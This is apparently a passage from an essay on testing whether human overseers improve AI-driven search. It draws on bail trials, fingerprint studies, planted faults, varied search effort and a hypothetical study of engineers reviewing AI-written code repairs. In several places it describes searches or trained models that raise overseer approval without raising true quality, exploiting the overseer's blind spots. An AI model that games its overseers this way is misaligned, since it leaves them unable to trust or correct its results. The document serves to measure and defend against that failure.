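If a search discards a design at the overseer's request, we may never learn whether the design was good. Similarly, if a judge requires a cash deposit before releasing someone, nobody learns how that person would have behaved without it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how randomisation can partly solve this problem. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the judge releases 600 people who then behave well in the first group and 620 in the second. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have behaved well if released, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both. The second group therefore had about 20 fewer unnecessary demands for cash bail.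 The researchers can also count the released people who behaved badly in each group. Together, these counts give the difference between the two groups' error rates, even though neither rate is known.

The algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge because it would have demanded cash bail too often. No group had received the algorithm's decisions directly, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits on its performance. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, those limits were narrow enough to show that the algorithm would have made more mistakes than the judge, so the judge's power to overrule it was valuable.

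Developers of a supervised search could send queries to the overseer only in randomly chosen runs. They could also keep a random sample of the candidates she rejects and test those later.

### Asking the same questions twice

The overall benefit doesn't show whether more checks would increase it. Repeating questions does, if the researchers know the right answers. The probability that an overseer is wrong both times is the average of e(x)², which gives

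Pr[wrong twice] = (average error rate)² + variance of e(x).

Ana and Ben both have an average error rate of 10%. Ana's error rate, e(x), is the same for every question, so when questions are repeated, she is wrong both times on 1% of them. Ben's e(x) has a variance of 9%, so he is wrong both times on 10%. If 200 questions each come up twice, Ana should have about two double errors and Ben about 20, and random variation is very unlikely to obscure that difference.

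In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, the average error, from noise, the unwanted scatter in judgements. Some of that scatter is occasion noise, where the same person judges the same case differently at different times. For yes-or-no questions, occasion noise can be measured without an answer key, as half the rate at which a person's repeated answers disagree. Errors that recur could come from a bias that everyone shares or from one person's habits, and telling these apart requires asking someone else too.

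In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on pairs of fingerprints they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. On the first test, the examiners had wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. They repeated 30.1% of those errors on the second, so they would be wrong twice on about 2.7% of true matches, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent.

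A different examiner would have repeated only about 19% of the errors, so both examiners would have been wrong on 1.7% of true matches. This suggests that about half of the excess over 0.8% came from prints that mislead examiners in general, and the other half from differences between examiners. A second look by the same examiner helps, but a second examiner is a better check.

The gap between tests must be long enough for people to forget their answers, because memory would make random errors look persistent. Memory may not have mattered much in the fingerprint study. When examiners saw the same print again within days, they repeated their earlier verdict on whether it was usable for identification 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months.

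Repeating questions can still miss a narrow blind spot. Carla, the overseer who is too tolerant on 2% of the filter settings, would be wrong twice on 2.6% of questions, compared with the 1.3% expected from her average error rate. But 200 randomly chosen questions would include only about four from that 2%, too few to make the difference noticeable.

### Planting items with known answers

Researchers can measure how often an overseer misses faults by planting faulty items in her normal work without telling her which they are. If she misses each planted fault independently with probability m, she catches all n of them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. When she does catch all n, the upper 95% confidence limit on m is the value that makes this probability 5%.

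| Planted faults, all caught | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. Suppose a tenth of real faults are of a type that the test left out and that she never notices. She could catch all 300 planted faults and still miss at least a tenth of the real ones.

Similar planted faults also provide less evidence than the same number of distinct ones. If the 300 planted faults are 30 versions each of ten basic faults, and the overseer either always recognises a basic fault or never does, the test contains only ten independent observations. The upper limit on her miss rate is then 26% instead of 1%. The test also needs sound items, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch every fault.

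Planting faults in an auditor's work changes how often she sees them, which can make her more alert. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for studies of auditors who see a stream of data that is "nearly all fine". A test with 300 planted faults would need about 30,000 items to keep faults to 1% of her work. A test with more frequent faults needs fewer items but probably underestimates her normal miss rate.

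Good planted errors take a lot of work to make. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with expert notes on the errors, and tests whether AI models can identify the actual error as well as reject the solution. Human overseers could take the same test. Someone who rejects a faulty proof by objecting to a correct step reaches the right verdict but has missed the real error, and may accept it in another proof.

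### Testing on what the search submits

All these tests should use queries that the overseer receives during the search. In the earlier design example, an overseer was right about 95% of all designs but wrong about 98% of those she accepted.

Xu and colleagues' experiment shows a smaller shift with real people. Individuals working alone answered 43.5% of all the questions correctly, and majority votes were correct on 49.9%. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy fell to 28.4%, while the model scored 37.7%. Questions that are hard for the model may also be hard for people, which would weaken the case for sending those questions to people.

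Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on these questions to 38.3%. That is less than one question better than the model alone on the 122-question test. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Automated fingerprint search is a practical case of this problem. A larger database contains more near-identical prints from different people, so the search could present examiners with more convincing false matches. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a test of 156 examiners on prints retrieved by the FBI's current search system. The examiners wrongly declared a match for 0.2% of the non-matching pairs, and one examiner made most of those errors. The researchers found no evidence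 that this rate was higher than in an earlier study that used a smaller database. This is good evidence that human oversight doesn't always fail when search gets stronger, although the task has long-established training and procedures.

A sample of queries describes the search as it was when the developers drew the sample. If they train the program further or let it examine more candidates, they need a new sample.

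### Varying the search effort

Developers can test whether the search has begun to exploit the overseer's mistakes by varying the number of candidates per task. They run it with, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, and record both her approval and the true quality of the result. If both keep rising, her judgement is still a useful guide at those levels. If approval rises while quality stalls or falls, more search is mainly finding candidates she overrates.

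Developers can save versions of a model at different stages of training and have the same group of people rate their answers in random order. Wen and colleagues compared only the versions before and after training, and found that approval rose while correctness barely changed. Testing intermediate versions would show when approval began to rise faster than correctness.

Each level also needs a run without the overseer. Otherwise, the program might account for the entire rise in quality, and no one would notice if her mistakes were making the results worse by a growing amount.

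Developers can get many points on the curve from one large pool. Once the overseer has ranked 1,000 candidates for a task, developers can simulate a search through ten candidates by repeatedly drawing ten at random and taking the one she ranked highest. They need to know the true quality of only the candidates selected this way.

Testing oversight on searches up to a certain size does not guarantee how it will perform on larger ones. If one in 10,000 candidates is misleading in a particular way, that type will appear in about 10% of searches through 1,000 candidates, but in 63% of searches through 10,000. Few experiments have tested human overseers on increasingly large searches, and Xu and colleagues describe the reliability of human input under these conditions as an open empirical problem.

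### Asking a slower panel

For many tasks, the best available standard is the judgment of a group of people with more time, expertise and tools than the overseer had. They can re-judge a random sample of her decisions without seeing her verdicts. The sample should include cases where she agreed with the machine, since reviewing only disagreements would miss any machine errors she accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing agreements to detect rubber-stamping.

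Random mistakes by the panel make the benefit look smaller, just as flipped labels narrow the gap between rules. If the panel misclassifies 5% of results, a true benefit of ten points looks like nine. Mistakes that the panel shares with the overseer are worse, because if she replaces a right answer with a wrong one that the panel also prefers, the change looks like an improvement.

People from the same organisation or profession are especially likely to share such preferences. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Colleagues on a review panel might well approve of the same choices.

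The same caution applies to some encouraging results. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, raters scored texts about end-of-life care. AI drafts revised by physicians received a high rating for medical validity about 85% of the time, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for texts by AI alone. Physicians therefore seem to have improved the drafts, but the raters were healthcare professionals, who may share the physicians' habits as well as their knowledge.

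AISI's agenda assumes that outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory discover. Where even a careful panel can't establish it, researchers can look for contradictions, for example by rewording a question without changing its meaning or swapping the order of two answers. If an overseer gives incompatible verdicts on 20% of pairs of equivalent questions, at least one verdict in each such pair is wrong, so her average error rate is at least 10%. Perfect consistency would not show that she is right, because a systematic error can lead her to the same wrong verdict however the question is worded.

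Researchers can test a human supervisor on tasks that resemble the original one but have known answers. The results apply to the original task only to the extent that the same kinds of mistake occur in both. On a question of values with no agreed standard, researchers can measure whether oversight brings results closer to a panel's considered opinion, but not whether it makes them better in any further sense.

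### A combined study

Suppose a company wants to know whether its engineers should review software repairs written by an AI program. It collects 400 old faults, each with a large set of hidden tests to establish whether a repair works. The program writes either 4 or 64 candidate repairs for each fault, and the company compares three methods:

1. **No overseer.** The program picks a repair using only its own automatic checks.
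2. **Stand-in.** The program ranks the repairs by how likely engineers are to approve them, based on past reviews, and submits the first.
3. **Engineer.** The program uses the same ranking, but an engineer inspects the first repair and either approves it or tells the program to submit the second.

Twenty engineers share the 800 reviews, and nobody sees the same fault at both levels of effort. A month later, they re-judge 200 of the repairs they saw from the 64-candidate search. They also review 100 planted repairs that don't work, half with ordinary mistakes and half that earlier reviewers had wrongly accepted. At ten minutes per review, all 1,100 reviews take each engineer about nine hours. Three outside experts then spend longer on a random sample of 60 submitted repairs to check the hidden tests. If they find no wrong verdicts, the tests' error rate on such repairs is probably below 5%.

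| Evidence | Counts for oversight | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Working repairs under each method | More with the engineer than with the stand-in or with no overseer | No more than with the stand-in, or fewer than with no overseer |
| Going from 4 candidates to 64 | Approval and working repairs both rise, and the engineer's advantage remains | Approval rises but the advantage shrinks or disappears |
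| Repeated reviews | Few double errors, so a second review would help | Most errors recur, so repeating reviews would add cost but little accuracy |
| Planted repairs | Engineers catch both kinds | Engineers catch ordinary mistakes but miss those that fooled others |
| Outside experts | They confirm the hidden tests' verdicts | They often find that repairs the engineers approved don't work, although the tests passed them |

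The company should decide in advance how large a benefit would justify the engineers' time. If two methods differ in outcome on about 60 of the 400 faults, the 95% margin of error on the benefit is about four percentage points, so the study can detect a seven-point benefit but could easily miss a two-point benefit. Results for other engineers are less certain, because only 20 took part.

A mixed result is quite possible. Suppose that with 4 candidates, 60% of repairs work with no overseer, 63% with the stand-in and 67% with the engineer. With 64 candidates, the figures are 68%, 65% and 65%, and the engineers' approval rate has risen from 75% to 92%. The engineers' benefit over no overseer has fallen from seven points to minus three. The three-point loss could be chance, but the ten-point fall probably isn't, since its margin of error is about five points. The company would have good evidence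 for using its engineers in the small search but none for relying on them in the large one. The large search without an overseer also gives about as many working repairs as the small search with an engineer, so the company would need some other reason to keep paying for the reviews, such as a type of fault that the hidden tests don't cover.
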